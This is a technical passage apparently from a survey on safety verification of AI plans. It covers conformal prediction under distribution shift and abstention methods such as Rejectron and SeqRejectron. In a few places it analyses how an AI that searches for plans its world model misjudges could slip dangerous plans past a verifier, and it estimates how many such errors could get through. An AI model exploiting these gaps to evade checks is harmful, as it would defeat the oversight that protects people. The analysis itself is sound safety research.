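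Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues also simulated a car at a busy junction, and it broke the safety constraint in only one of 100 runs. The theorem doesn't fully cover this result. The researchers divided the 5% among only 30 of each run's 60 steps because they had few calibration trajectories. They also loosened the constraint so that the planner would always find a solution, and used the smallest radius found at any time for each forecast length.

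A planner may fail to find a solution because a plan that looks safe now may not look safe after the next observation. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) reports a test in which a planner of the earlier kind classified its destination as safe at the start and unsafe two steps later, which left it with no permitted plan. The paper's new planner avoided this. Its regions were also tighter, and contained 973 of 1,000 test trajectories, compared with 984 for the earlier method.

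Engineers also use conformal prediction to check a trained component before use. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues give each test case a score that is negative if the output meets a requirement and positive if it doesn't. The component passes if the threshold is below zero. With α = 5%, the chance that a component passes and then fails on the next case is at most 5%. If few components pass, the failure rate among those that do could be much higher.

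A verifier that blocks plans has the same problem, because most of the misses may be among the few plans it lets through, especially if the AI searches for plans whose dangers the model fails to predict.

The pedestrian proof also assumes that the car's actions don't change how the pedestrians behave, and this assumption matters more for AI safety. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues consider it approximately true of a car that drives cautiously, but accept that it may fail when a robot comes too close to someone. A world model of an AI's effects on society can't use this assumption, because its purpose is to predict how people will respond to what the AI does. The calibration cases would have to include people's responses to the same mix of actions that the AI will later choose.

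Coverage can fall far below its target when the mix of actions changes, even if the physics stays the same. When Mittal and Gupta calibrated their robot model mostly on small arm movements and tested it mostly on large ones, prediction sets meant to contain 90% of outcomes contained only 55.0%.

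## Conformal prediction when conditions change

Conformal margins fail when the mix of situations and actions changes, because the old errors no longer represent the new ones. Statisticians can give more weight to the old cases that are more likely under the new conditions, widen the margin to allow for a limited change, or keep adjusting it as outcomes come in. Each repair replaces the assumption of exchangeability (that every order of the cases is equally probable) with another assumption, which may be no easier to check.

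### Reweighting the old cases

Suppose the heating controller's log holds 100 calibration nights. The forecast was off by at most 1 °C on the 90 mild nights and by more than 1 °C on the 10 cold ones. For 90% coverage, ordinary conformal prediction uses the 91st smallest error as its margin, which is the smallest of the ten cold-night errors. This works if next winter resembles the log. But if 40% of next winter's nights are cold, the margin will cover nearly all the mild nights and only about one cold night in eleven, so overall coverage will be about 64%.

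Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct this with weights. Let w(x) be how many times likelier situation x is in use than it was in the log. Here w is 40%/10% = 4 for a cold night and 60%/90% = 2/3 for a mild one. When a new situation x comes up, the error from old case i counts with the share

pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / [w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)].

The remaining share, w(x) divided by the same total, goes to an imaginary infinite error that stands in for the new case. The threshold is the first error, counting up from the smallest, at which the cumulative share reaches 1 − α. If the new night is cold, the total is 60 + 40 + 4 = 104. The mild nights together have 57.7% and each cold night has 3.8%, so the cumulative share reaches 90% at the ninth of the ten cold-night errors. The threshold moves from the smallest cold-night error to the second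 largest.

This works because the weights determine each case's chance of being the new one when nothing shows which of the n + 1 cases is new. If all the cases came from one distribution, those chances would be equal. After a covariate shift, they are proportional to the weights, so each case's share of the total weight is the true chance that its error is the new one. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that similar weights can handle a change in how often each outcome occurs, if each outcome still goes with the same kinds of situation.

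Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They split the data at random 5,000 times and chose test cases so that some conditions were over-represented. With a 90% target, ordinary intervals covered 82.2% of these cases, and intervals that used the true weights covered 90.8%.

Weighting has a cost, because a few heavily weighted cases come to decide the margin. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

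(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

For the 100 nights, this is 100²/200 = 50. The reduction can be larger for rare situations. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one kind of situation becomes 21 times likelier and the rest hardly change. Any bound that scales with the largest weight is then as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller. If a new night had a weight of 12, the infinite error would have a share of 12/112, or 10.7%, and the 90% set would include every temperature. The user could at least tell from this that the log holds too few nights of that kind.

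### Where the weights come from

The proof requires that each situation and action leads to the same outcomes as before, and that anything that can happen in use could also have appeared in the log. It also requires the true weights, which users generally have to estimate.

They can estimate the weights without waiting for outcomes. They collect situations from the log and from the new conditions, in equal numbers, and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability p that a situation comes from the new conditions, its estimated weight is p/(1 − p). In the wing-noise test, weights from two kinds of classifier each gave average coverage of 91.0%. One of the classifiers sometimes gave a p of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited p to between 0.01 and 0.99.

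That success can't become a general guarantee. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) proves that when the weights are unknown and outcomes can be any number, a method that reaches its target coverage under every possible covariate shift with finite data must produce sets of infinite average size. *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (2022) has a similar result, which doesn't apply when the shift is known. The first paper also offers a method whose coverage approaches the target as the data grow. Its shortfall is roughly the product of the error in the weights and the error in a model of how the error scores depend on the situation, so the shortfall is small if either the weights or the model is accurate.

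The paper also calls the premise of unchanged outcomes "not testable without an additional condition". The data from the new conditions contain situations but no outcomes, so they cannot show whether the outcomes have changed.

### A robot arm with a new policy

A new policy for choosing actions shifts the mix even if the world stays the same. Mittal and Gupta split the weight for this case into two factors:

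w(s, a) = [d_new(s)/d_old(s)] × [π_new(a | s)/π_old(a | s)].

The ratio of the d terms compares how often the two policies lead to situation s, and the ratio of the π terms compares how often they choose action a once there. When the policies each make a single decision from the same starting situations, the d terms cancel.

The experiment kept the robot-arm model fixed and changed only the mix of movements among the same 192 recorded transitions, which came from 15 episodes. The model's error was the difference between the predicted and actual encodings of the next camera image. Larger movements tended to have larger errors, with a correlation of 0.80.

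To simulate a change of policy, Mittal and Gupta ranked the transitions by size of movement on a scale g from −1 to 1. They drew calibration cases with probability proportional to e^(−λg), which favours small movements, and test cases with probability proportional to e^(λg), which favours large ones. At λ = 1.5, the largest movements were 20 times likelier in the test than in calibration. For each λ they drew 500 calibration cases and 10,000 test cases, and repeated the whole procedure 50 times. A classifier trained on separate draws supplied the learned weights. Coverage with a 90% target was as follows:

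| λ | Total variation distance between the mixes | Ordinary | True weights | Learned weights | Learned weights, capped at 5 | Effective sample, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 24.6% | 81.6% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 1 | 46.4% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 1.5 | 63.7% | 55.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

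Learned weights did as well as the true ones, and the average margin with them grew by only 8% between λ = 0 and λ = 1.5. The last two columns show a trade-off in capping large weights, which engineers often do so that a few cases don't dominate. At λ = 1.5, a cap of 5 raised the effective sample from 73 to 125, but coverage under the real policy fell to 83.8% because the capped weights describe a policy that makes fewer large movements.

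Mittal and Gupta also prove how much coverage a given error in the weights can cost. Let Q be the true mix in use and Q̂ the mix that the estimated weights imply. Coverage is then at least

1 − α − TV(Q, Q̂),

where TV is the total variation distance. At λ = 1.5 this distance was 0.9%, so the bound was 89.1%. Users would rarely know Q, however, so Mittal and Gupta derive a second bound from the classifier:

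1 − α − [1/(ργ)] × √(Δ/2).

ρ is the share of the classifier's cases that come from the new policy, and γ is the limit that keeps its probabilities between γ and 1 − γ. Δ is its regret, the amount by which its average log loss exceeds that of the best possible classifier. Log loss penalises a low probability for the right answer. The proof checker Lean has verified the algebra for finite sets of cases. In the experiment ρ was 0.5 and γ was 0.05, so the square root is multiplied by 40 and even a tiny regret lowers the bound a lot. At λ = 1.5 the bound on coverage was only 66.5%, so someone who relied on it would have to plan for the sets to miss one outcome in three, although they actually missed about one in eleven.

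Mittal and Gupta could obtain even this bound only because they had created both mixes and could calculate the regret exactly. Elsewhere that calculation is impossible, because nobody knows how well the best possible classifier would do. They show how to bound the regret from a finite sample, but one condition is that the candidates include the best classifier, which resembles the requirement that the true theory be on the list. The learning task was also easy. The classifier's only input was the rank of the movement, and its mathematical form was exactly right, whereas a real new policy could differ from the old one in thousands of respects.

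The design leaves out three harder problems. The first is dynamics shift, because each recorded transition kept its outcome in every test. If the arm's gripper had worn smooth, the prediction errors could have grown while the weights, which depend only on situations and actions, stayed the same. The second is new actions. Both policies had some chance of choosing every movement, but an action that the old policy never took has no recorded errors to reweight. The third is long rollouts, since the predictions covered a single step. A whole trajectory's weight is the product of the action-probability ratios at each step. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of 20 actions in a row, the weight is 2²⁰, or about a million, and one such recording can outweigh all the others.

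### Allowing for a limited change

Robust conformal prediction requires the user to say how far conditions might shift, but not in which direction. Rahaman and colleagues describe the general form, which sets a threshold that reaches the target coverage for every distribution of errors within a distance r of the calibration distribution.

The simplest version uses total variation distance. If the two error distributions are at most ε apart, coverage can fall by at most ε, so a user who wants coverage of 1 − α can calibrate for 1 − α + ε. For 90% coverage with ε = 4%, the user would take the 94% threshold. Once ε reaches 10%, the set has to include every possible value. In Mittal and Gupta's hardest test, coverage fell by 35 percentage points, so the two distributions were at least 35% apart, far more than this method could correct for.

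A finer measure allows for every error growing slightly and a small share of errors changing without limit. If the heating forecasts might get worse by up to 0.5 °C, except on 4% of nights when anything could happen, the user takes the 94% threshold and adds 0.5 °C. The same change can be tiny by one measure and large by another. Mittal and Gupta construct two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1 that differ in alternating narrow strips. With a thousand pairs of strips, moving probability an average distance of about 0.0001 turns one distribution into the other, but their total variation distance can be 25%.

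Unlike weighting, this method covers changes from any cause, such as a worn gripper or a demolished wall, as long as the errors stay within the stated distance. But somebody has to choose that distance, and the calibration data contain no information about it.

Rahaman and colleagues try to keep the distance small. They assume that road users' behaviour depends on something observable, such as traffic density or visibility. They train a generator of artificial trajectories on data from a range of conditions, set it to the density the car currently observes, and calibrate on its output. The robust margin then only has to cover the gap between the generator and reality. This makes sense for traffic, where developers can record many densities in advance. It would be much harder to find an observable quantity that captures how a society's reaction to an AI system is changing.

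### Correcting the margin as outcomes arrive

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about how conditions change. After each prediction it updates the miss rate that it uses to calculate the next set:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − mₜ).

Here α is the target miss rate, η is a step size, and mₜ is 1 if the last outcome fell outside its set and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers αₜ, which widens the next set, and a hit raises αₜ slightly.

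The long-run guarantee takes little more than addition. If αₜ drops to zero or below, the set includes every outcome, so there is no miss and αₜ rises again. If αₜ reaches 1, the set is empty, so there is a miss and αₜ falls. It therefore stays between −η and 1 + η. Adding up T updates gives

(share of misses) − α = (α₁ − αₜ₌ₜₒₜₐₗ)/(ηT),

where αₜ₌ₜₒₜₐₗ is the value after the last update. With α and α₁ both 10%, η = 0.05 and 1,000 predictions, the share of misses has to be between 8.1% and 10.3%. This holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

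The bound doesn't restrict when the misses occur, so even a method that alternated suitably between sets containing every possible outcome and sets containing none would meet it. Rahaman and colleagues object that such time-averaged guarantees don't ensure safety at each moment.

The correction also comes after the harm. Suppose a wall comes down and the heating forecasts become useless. Three consecutive misses take αₜ from 0.10 to 0.055, 0.01 and then −0.035, after which the sets include every temperature for about a week and a verifier would block every plan. If each miss caused the pipes to freeze and burst, the house would have flooded three times by then. The method is excellent for forecasts that people check every morning and whose errors do little harm, but it has little to offer if the outcome takes years to appear or the first miss is a catastrophe.

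Some developers recalibrate while the predictor is still learning. In *UNIQ*, Upadhyay (2026) periodically recalculates a conformal threshold while training a reinforcement-learning program, and uses it to set how cautious the program is. Upadhyay notes that the coverage guarantee holds at the moment of calibration, not throughout training, and treats the threshold as a scale factor rather than a guarantee for each situation.

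### When a new policy changes how others behave

A planner can also cause the shift that invalidates its own margin. Suppose a driverless car's developers calibrate the error margin on its predictions of pedestrians' movements while the car drives slowly and keeps its distance. The margin is small, so the planner chooses a faster route that passes closer to people. They step back or hesitate, which they hadn't done before, and the old margin is no longer valid. The developers can recalibrate on the new behaviour, but that changes the margin and therefore the route, which may change the behaviour again.

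Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, deal with this by limiting how much can change in one update. The car drives repeatedly under its current policy, and the developers calculate a conformal threshold q from the pedestrians' movements. Before switching to a new policy, they choose a margin

r_new ≥ q + β × (largest change in the car's controls),

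where β is the most that a pedestrian's position can shift for each unit of change in the controls. This is a circular condition, because the new controls depend on the new margin. They solve it by assuming that the planner's controls change smoothly with the margin, which replaces the last term with κ|r_new − r_old| for some constant κ below 1. If the old margin is 2 metres, q is 0.8 metres and κ is 0.5, the smallest valid new margin is 1.2 metres, since 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. After another round with the same q, it is about 0.93 metres.

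If the margin meets this condition and the planner finds a route that respects it, the new policy is safe with probability at least 1 − α, with confidence 1 − δ over the calibration data. This guarantee requires that the starting policy is safe and that β is a true upper limit. The confidence level applies to each update separately, so with δ = 5%, as in the experiments, the chance that the guarantee holds for all of 20 updates could be as low as 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

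They simulated a pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car, with a predictor that ignores the car. Their method shrank the margin to about 0.78 metres and kept coverage at or above its 90% target. When they recalibrated after each update but left out the extra term, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds. The likely reason is that the first, very wide margin kept the car far away, so the pedestrian hardly reacted and a small margin looked sufficient in the data. In another simulation, with five other drones, every method avoided all collisions, with or without the extra term. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions themselves, so the change of policy had little effect on their behaviour.

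A follow-up paper, *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026), applies the same idea to errors in a model of the controlled system itself. In one example, a conformal margin makes a safe system unsafe. The model has the effect of the controls backwards, so an action that it predicts will move the system away from danger moves it closer. The calibration policy happens to be safe anyway, and the margin correctly describes the model's errors under that policy. But a controller that adds the margin pushes harder in the wrong direction. Safety falls from 100% to zero, and so does coverage.

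In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles and a coverage target of 90%, a margin calibrated only once covered 66.8% of the new errors, simple recalibration covered 87.2%, and the bounded updates covered 99.8%. All three kept the vehicle safe in every run, so losing coverage doesn't always lead to harm. The bounded updates exceeded the target partly because of their confidence requirement. With 200 trajectories, 90% coverage at 95% confidence already requires the 198th smallest error. Another drawback is that the general formula for β grows exponentially with the length of the plan. If a disturbance can grow by 10% at each step, it can grow 117-fold over 50 steps.

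Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, limit the change of policy directly. They start with a policy π₀ that is already known to be safe enough and a new one, π, that performs better but is untested. The system then chooses actions with probability proportional to

min(π(a | x), β₀π₀(a | x)),

where the cap β₀ limits how much likelier an action can become. They raise the cap step by step and estimate the risk at each level from reweighted data on the safe policy, counting the unseen next case as the worst possible. They stop before the estimate exceeds the user's tolerance.

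This avoids the hardest part of weighting, because developers who know both policies' action probabilities don't have to estimate that ratio from data. It also avoids new actions, since any action the safe policy would never take keeps a probability of zero. The proof allows the risk to exceed the tolerance by an amount that depends on how much the chosen cap would change if one calibration case were replaced. In practice, Prinster and colleagues approximate the weights because the exact ones take too long to compute.

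In one test, a language model designed sequences of symbols that had to obey certain rules. Without a cap, the share that broke the rules rose above 80%. With a cap, the method controlled this share. Moderate caps produced the best designs because the model wasted fewer attempts, but they had tolerances above 60%, which suits cheap design experiments and would be useless for preventing disasters. The guarantee is also an average over situations, and it assumes that the mix of situations stays stable and that the world responds to a given action as before. The pedestrian method allows people's responses to change, but it needs a limit on that change.

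*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends bounded updates to several agents that share a task. It distinguishes coverage after every update from weaker results in related work, such as proofs that repeated recalibration eventually settles or that the average miss rate matches its target. The difference matters for a safety check because harm can occur before the process settles.

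### Which premises people can test

In an open environment, the mix of actions is the easiest part to check. Developers can often calculate how likely their system is to choose each action, and a short trial shows which situations it encounters. They can only partly test overlap with the old data, because a trial can reveal situations missing from that data but not those missing from both.

Only new outcomes can show whether outcomes have stayed the same. If a 90% margin still holds, the chance of eight or more misses in 20 independent new cases is less than 1 in 1,000, so a large dynamics shift soon shows up in ordinary cases. But ordinary cases provide little evidence about rare or dangerous actions, which have to be taken before anyone can check their outcomes. The distance stated in the robust methods can also be checked only with new outcomes. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues object that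 such methods require exact knowledge of the set of permitted distributions. Anyone with enough outcomes from the new conditions to measure the distance could recalibrate on those outcomes instead.

A limit on how strongly others react is plausible for pedestrians, because the human body limits how fast they can walk, but societies have no comparable limit. A small change in what a bank says can start a run on it, because each customer reacts to the others, so the true β may be very large. Each update also needs many trials under the current policy, which no economy can provide.

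Unlike the other methods, adaptive conformal inference depends on a condition that users can check, which is whether outcomes are arriving. Its guarantee is therefore the easiest to rely on, but it limits only the average number of misses. The weighted and robust methods, and those that bound each update, can limit the risk of the next action. In an open society, though, their guarantees depend on how people will respond to actions nobody has taken yet, which developers can't check in advance.

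## Abstention with provable error bounds

To be useful, a guarantee about abstention has to limit refusals as well as errors, because a world model can avoid all errors by never making a prediction. Conformal prediction avoids errors in much the same way when it has too few calibration cases and returns a set that includes every possible outcome. But the guarantee can't limit refusals everywhere, because refusing every case may be right in conditions quite unlike the data. Researchers therefore ask for few errors in the conditions of use and few refusals in the conditions that the data came from.

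Most of the theory concerns yes-or-no questions, which suits a safety check. The model has to learn a rule that determines whether the outcome is acceptable for each situation and action.

### Never being wrong

In the framework of *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008), an adversary presents cases one at a time, and the learner must either answer correctly or say "I don't know". One wrong answer makes the whole run a failure. After each "I don't know", the learner is shown the right answer. It starts with a list of candidate rules, one of which is true, and the aim is to limit how often it says "I don't know".

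The simplest method keeps every rule that fits the answers so far and replies only when all of them agree. When it refuses, the correct answer then eliminates at least one rule, so a list of N rules leads to at most N − 1 refusals. Li and colleagues give the example of a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With 20 regulars, there are 380 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. The owner can therefore learn to predict fights with at most 379 refusals, even though more than a million groups could turn up.

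Other problems can require far more refusals. Suppose 20 yes-or-no settings describe an action, and exactly one of the 1,048,576 combinations is dangerous. A learner allowed no mistakes may have to refuse 1,048,575 times, because any new combination could be the dangerous one until the learner has come across it. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum use an example of this form in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions* and point out that a learner allowed one mistake needs no refusals, because it can call every action safe until one turns out to be dangerous.

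They also show that k permitted mistakes reduce the refusals for any list of N rules to at most

(k + 1)N^(1/(k + 1)).

With a million rules, the learner may refuse to answer up to 999,999 times if it is allowed no mistakes, 2,000 times if it is allowed one, and 300 times if it is allowed two. It gives the majority's answer when only a small minority of the remaining rules disagree, so a mistake eliminates all but that minority.

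This trade-off works very well when mistakes do little harm, but in a safety check the one permitted mistake could cause the catastrophe. The framework also needs someone to supply the right answer after every refusal, and for a dangerous plan, getting that answer could mean carrying out the plan. Li and colleagues designed the framework for programs that explore by trying actions whose effects they can't yet predict.

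### Allowing a few errors

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows a bounded rate of error instead of requiring perfection. Its framework, PQ learning, is named after the distribution P of familiar cases and the distribution Q of cases met in use. The learner receives n cases from P, labelled with the right answers, and n unlabelled cases from Q. It produces a rule h and a set of cases to apply it to, and refuses all others. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of Q cases that it accepts and gets wrong, plus the share of P cases that it refuses, must be at most ε. This must hold for every P and Q, however different.

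Their simplest example is a rule that is true inside some interval on a line and false outside it. Suppose the pipes in the house vibrate, and may eventually leak, only when the boiler water is within a certain range of temperatures. If the log shows vibration at every reading from 55 to 60 °C and none at or below 52 °C or at or above 63 °C, the lower limit of the range must lie between 52 and 55 °C and the upper limit between 60 and 63 °C. If the controller makes no prediction in those two gaps, it will never be wrong elsewhere.

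If the log shows no vibration, the range where vibration occurs could still lie between any two neighbouring readings. Refusing in every gap would mean refusing almost every new temperature, even if conditions stayed the same. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gives this as a general reason not to refuse every case that the data leave undecided. If the controller is first given 1,000 temperatures planned for next winter, it can refuse only in gaps that contain more than ten of them and predict no vibration elsewhere. The range fits inside a single gap, so at most ten of the 1,000 predictions can be wrong.

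Goldwasser and colleagues do the same for other kinds of rule with an algorithm called Rejectron:

1. Fit a rule h that gets every labelled case right.
2. Among all the rules that also get every labelled case right, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most unlabelled cases not yet refused.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the unlabelled cases, refuse every case on which c and h differ, and go back to step 2.
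4. Otherwise stop, and use h on everything not refused.

The true rule is one of the candidates in step 2. If h were still wrong on more than a share ε of the unlabelled cases, the true rule would disagree with it on all of those cases and the search would continue. So when the search stops, h's remaining errors cover at most a share ε of the unlabelled cases. The algorithm refuses more than a share ε of the unlabelled cases in each round, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. It never refuses a labelled case, because h and the candidate it is compared with both get those right, and with so few rounds it seldom refuses other familiar cases either.

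An ordinary ensemble leaves it to chance whether its members disagree in the places that matter. Rejectron searches for the disagreement.

How much data this takes depends on the variety of rules, which theorists measure by the VC dimension d. This is the largest number of cases for which the class contains a rule for every possible combination of answers. For intervals it is 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. Rejectron refuses at most a share ε of familiar cases and makes errors on at most 2ε of the cases in use, where

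ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

With d = 2, n = 100,000 and δ = 5%, that gives at most 4.5% refusals and 8.9% errors. Apart from the logarithm, ε shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so halving it takes about four times as much data. When conditions stay the same, standard methods achieve errors in proportion to d/n, so twice the data is enough to halve them. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that when conditions can change, no learner can do better than a constant times √(d/n) for some classes of rules.

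The bound limits wrong answers as a share of all cases the learner meets in use, including those it refuses to answer. If it refuses 95% of cases and the bound is 5%, every answer it gives could be wrong.

### Why the learner must see the new cases

To show what happens when a method doesn't use unlabelled cases, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on 56,000 images of eight handwritten lower-case letters. For each letter, they found one image that the classifier got wrong and made 3,000 copies, slightly changing one pixel in each. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary images. SelectiveNet, then a leading method, chooses what to refuse without using the unlabelled images, and it misclassified the copies. On another mixture, where half the letters were capitals, its error rate was only 0.8%.

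Any method that fixes its refusals beforehand has this weakness, because an adversary needs only one accepted error, which it can then repeat. A learner that sees the whole batch can detect 3,000 almost identical images instead of the expected few. A simplified relative of Rejectron, which trains a program to tell new images from old ones, kept both errors and refusals low on both mixtures.

The same theory covers an AI that searches for plans whose dangers the world model fails to predict. Such a search makes an ordinary average error rate unreliable, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove a version of their bound that holds even when an adversary chooses the unlabelled cases after studying h. The verifier has to collect the whole batch of proposals before deciding which to refuse, and the bound applies to the batch as a whole. With intervals, 100,000 labelled cases, 100,000 proposals and 95%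 confidence, up to about 2,660 errors could get through, and all of them could be dangerous plans.

### The price of refusing

Refusals in use have no fixed limit, but Goldwasser and colleagues relate them to refusals in familiar conditions:

refusals in use ≤ refusals in familiar conditions + TV(P, Q),

where TV is the total variation distance. One can turn a draw from P into a draw from Q by changing it with probability TV(P, Q), and only the changed cases can add refusals. If the learner refuses 4.5% of familiar cases and the distance is 30%, it refuses at most 34.5% of cases in use. If P and Q have nothing in common, the distance is 100% and the learner may refuse everything.

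Kalai and Kanade instead give each refusal a fixed cost α, where an error costs 1. Their method chooses refusals to minimise the worst total cost under any rule that fits the labelled data. The average cost is then at most

α × TV(P, Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n.

With α = 0.1, a distance of 30% and the same d and n as before, this formula gives 0.03 + 0.0007. The second term shrinks almost in inverse proportion to the amount of data, which is much better than Rejectron's rate, but it does not shrink with α. So if errors are considered so catastrophic that a refusal is less than 0.07% as bad, always refusing has a better guarantee than the formula gives.

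### Refusing one case or a whole setting

A developer might prefer to decide once whether to use a model in a new country at all. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study a learner that either rejects the whole set of new, unlabelled cases or accepts it and supplies a rule with an error rate of at most ε. The learner must nearly always accept if the new distribution is the same as the old one. One of their tests compares the averages of the inputs, and of their squares and products, in the familiar and new data, and rejects the new set if any average differs too much. The method runs efficiently for several classes of rules, provided the familiar data follow a known distribution such as a bell curve.

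Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that without such an assumption about the familiar data, judging a whole set of cases at once is no easier for a computer than deciding which individual cases to refuse. They show how to turn any efficient method for the first task into an efficient method for the second, and researchers already knew how to do the reverse.

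If the whole-set method accepts, its rule can be used as it is, because it makes few errors and never refuses. If the method rejects, it has distinguished the set of familiar cases from the set of new ones. When familiar cases are then replaced with new ones, one at a time, the chance of rejection must rise noticeably at some replacement, which gives a weak test of whether a single case is familiar or new. Klivans, Patel and colleagues use such tests repeatedly to divide the cases into regions. In regions that the whole-set method accepts, its rule gives the answers. In regions where nearly all the cases are new, the combined method refuses to answer. The remaining regions contain almost only familiar cases, so any answer will do there, because cases from these regions hardly ever come up in use.

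Some of the simplest rules in machine learning add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. The proof also implies that an efficient whole-set method for these rules, with no assumptions about the data, would solve a learning problem that was still open after decades of work. Klivans, Patel and colleagues avoid this difficulty by letting the learner query the correct answer for any case before it receives the new set. In a world model of society, that would require someone who already knows what any hypothetical action would cause.

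### Knowing when to stop

These results treat each case separately, but in a plan, an early mistake changes every later situation. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to sequences with an algorithm called SeqRejectron, which learns to imitate an expert and so doesn't have to predict outcomes. It uses recordings of the expert's situations and actions in a familiar environment, and of only the situations the same expert encounters in a new one. For example, a developer of driverless cars might have full data from its own fleet but only dashcam videos from another city, with no record of the steering.

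Unlike most of the conformal methods, this one allows any dynamics shift, so the new environment may respond to actions in completely different ways. The learner produces a policy and a rule for when to stop. It should rarely stop in the familiar environment. In the new one, it should have low regret, which is the loss it accumulates before stopping minus the expert's loss over the same steps.

Running Rejectron separately at every step would need data proportional to the square of the number of steps. SeqRejectron instead evaluates the sequence as a whole. It picks any policy that matches all the expert's recorded actions as its base, then chooses a small set of other policies that also match them, called validators. It follows the base policy until a validator would act differently, and then it stops.

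If the expert's own policy were one of the validators, the program would always stop before departing from it. That policy is unknown, but a few well-chosen validators can take its place. Suppose we draw K validators and one more policy at random from the same pool. On any recording, each of the K + 1 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the base, so the extra one is strictly first with probability at most 1/(K + 1). Conformal prediction relies on the same ranking argument. A theorem from game theory then shows that validators can be drawn so that this bound holds for every policy in the pool, including the expert's.

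Let |Π| be the number of candidate policies, m the number of recordings with actions and n the number without. The user also chooses η, which limits how often the validators may stop too late. Goel and colleagues define

Z = (⌈log₂(5/δ)⌉ × ⌈2/η⌉ + 1) ln|Π| + ln(5/δ).

If the computer searches long enough for the validators, then with probability at least 1 − δ the program stops in at most a share Z/m of familiar runs, and its regret is at most

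C × [η + √(2ηZ/n) + 3Z/n],

where C is the largest possible cost of a run.

With a million candidate policies, η = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 100,000 recordings of each kind, the first bracket in Z is 7 × 20 + 1 = 141 and ln|Π| is 13.8, so Z is about 1,953. The program then stops in at most 1.95% of familiar runs. Its regret is at most about 0.221 (0.1 + 0.062 + 0.059) times the maximum cost, and neither bound depends on the number of steps.

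The second figure is much weaker than the first. It means that in up to 22% of runs in the new environment, the program may act differently from the expert before it stops. If the worst possible outcome is a catastrophe, the theorem guarantees only that the risk of catastrophe is at most 22 percentage points higher than under the expert. A million recordings of each kind, with η = 0.03, would lower this limit to about 7 points.

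The program may also stop very often in the new environment. The limit on stopping there is Z/m plus the total variation distance between the expert's whole sequences of situations in the two environments. That distance can be large after many steps even if each step differs little.

### What happened in simulations

Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version, which the theorem doesn't cover, on five simulated tasks. The base policy learned from 30 recordings, and the expert took over when the program stopped. The researchers measured how much these handovers closed the performance gap between the base policy and the expert in the altered environment. For a pendulum made 40% heavier, they closed 99.8% of the gap, and the program stopped in only 2.4% of familiar runs. For a two-legged walker with its motors cut to 40% of their usual strength, they closed 51%, and the program stopped in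 1.6% of familiar runs. The results for three video games in harder modes fell between these two.

The choice of validators mattered a lot in some tasks. With the walker, policies trained only to copy the expert closed 16% of the gap, compared with 51% for policies also trained to disagree with the base on the new recordings. In an easier version of one game, the expert had taken the same action in every familiar situation, so policies trained only to copy it never disagreed and the program never stopped. But in every task except the pendulum, a simple vote among all the candidate policies did about as well as the carefully chosen validators.

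The method did worst when the change didn't lead to unfamiliar situations. After a single shove at the start of a run, the walker was soon in situations much like those in its training data, and the method closed none of the gap. Under milder changes, such as wind, it closed 11 to 14%.

### The premises in an open society

Both algorithms need unlabelled data from the new conditions. For single decisions this is realistic, because a verifier can collect the AI's proposals and the situations they apply to before anyone carries them out. SeqRejectron needs complete recordings of an expert acting in the new setting, because later situations depend on how the world responds to earlier actions. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that such recordings may not exist before deployment. No expert has guided a society through the arrival of a powerful AI. Even if one had, low regret would mean only that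 the program did not do much worse than that expert.

The class of candidate rules must also include the right one. This resembles the requirement that the true theory be on the list, and again a longer list helps but has a drawback. The amount of data SeqRejectron needs grows with the number of policies, though only logarithmically. A neural network that takes a million bits to describe, tiny by current standards, is one of 2^1,000,000 candidates, so the bounds above would require about five billion recordings of each kind.

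These guarantees weaken considerably when no rule in the class is exactly right. If the best rule is wrong 1% of the time both in familiar conditions and in use, no PQ learner can guarantee that its error rate in use and its refusal rate in familiar conditions will both stay below about 3.5%. Goel and colleagues give a version of their theorem for an expert whose policy is missing from the class. If the closest candidate departs from the expert at some point in 1% of runs, choosing the parameters to balance the two bounds leaves both at about 60%, even with unlimited data.

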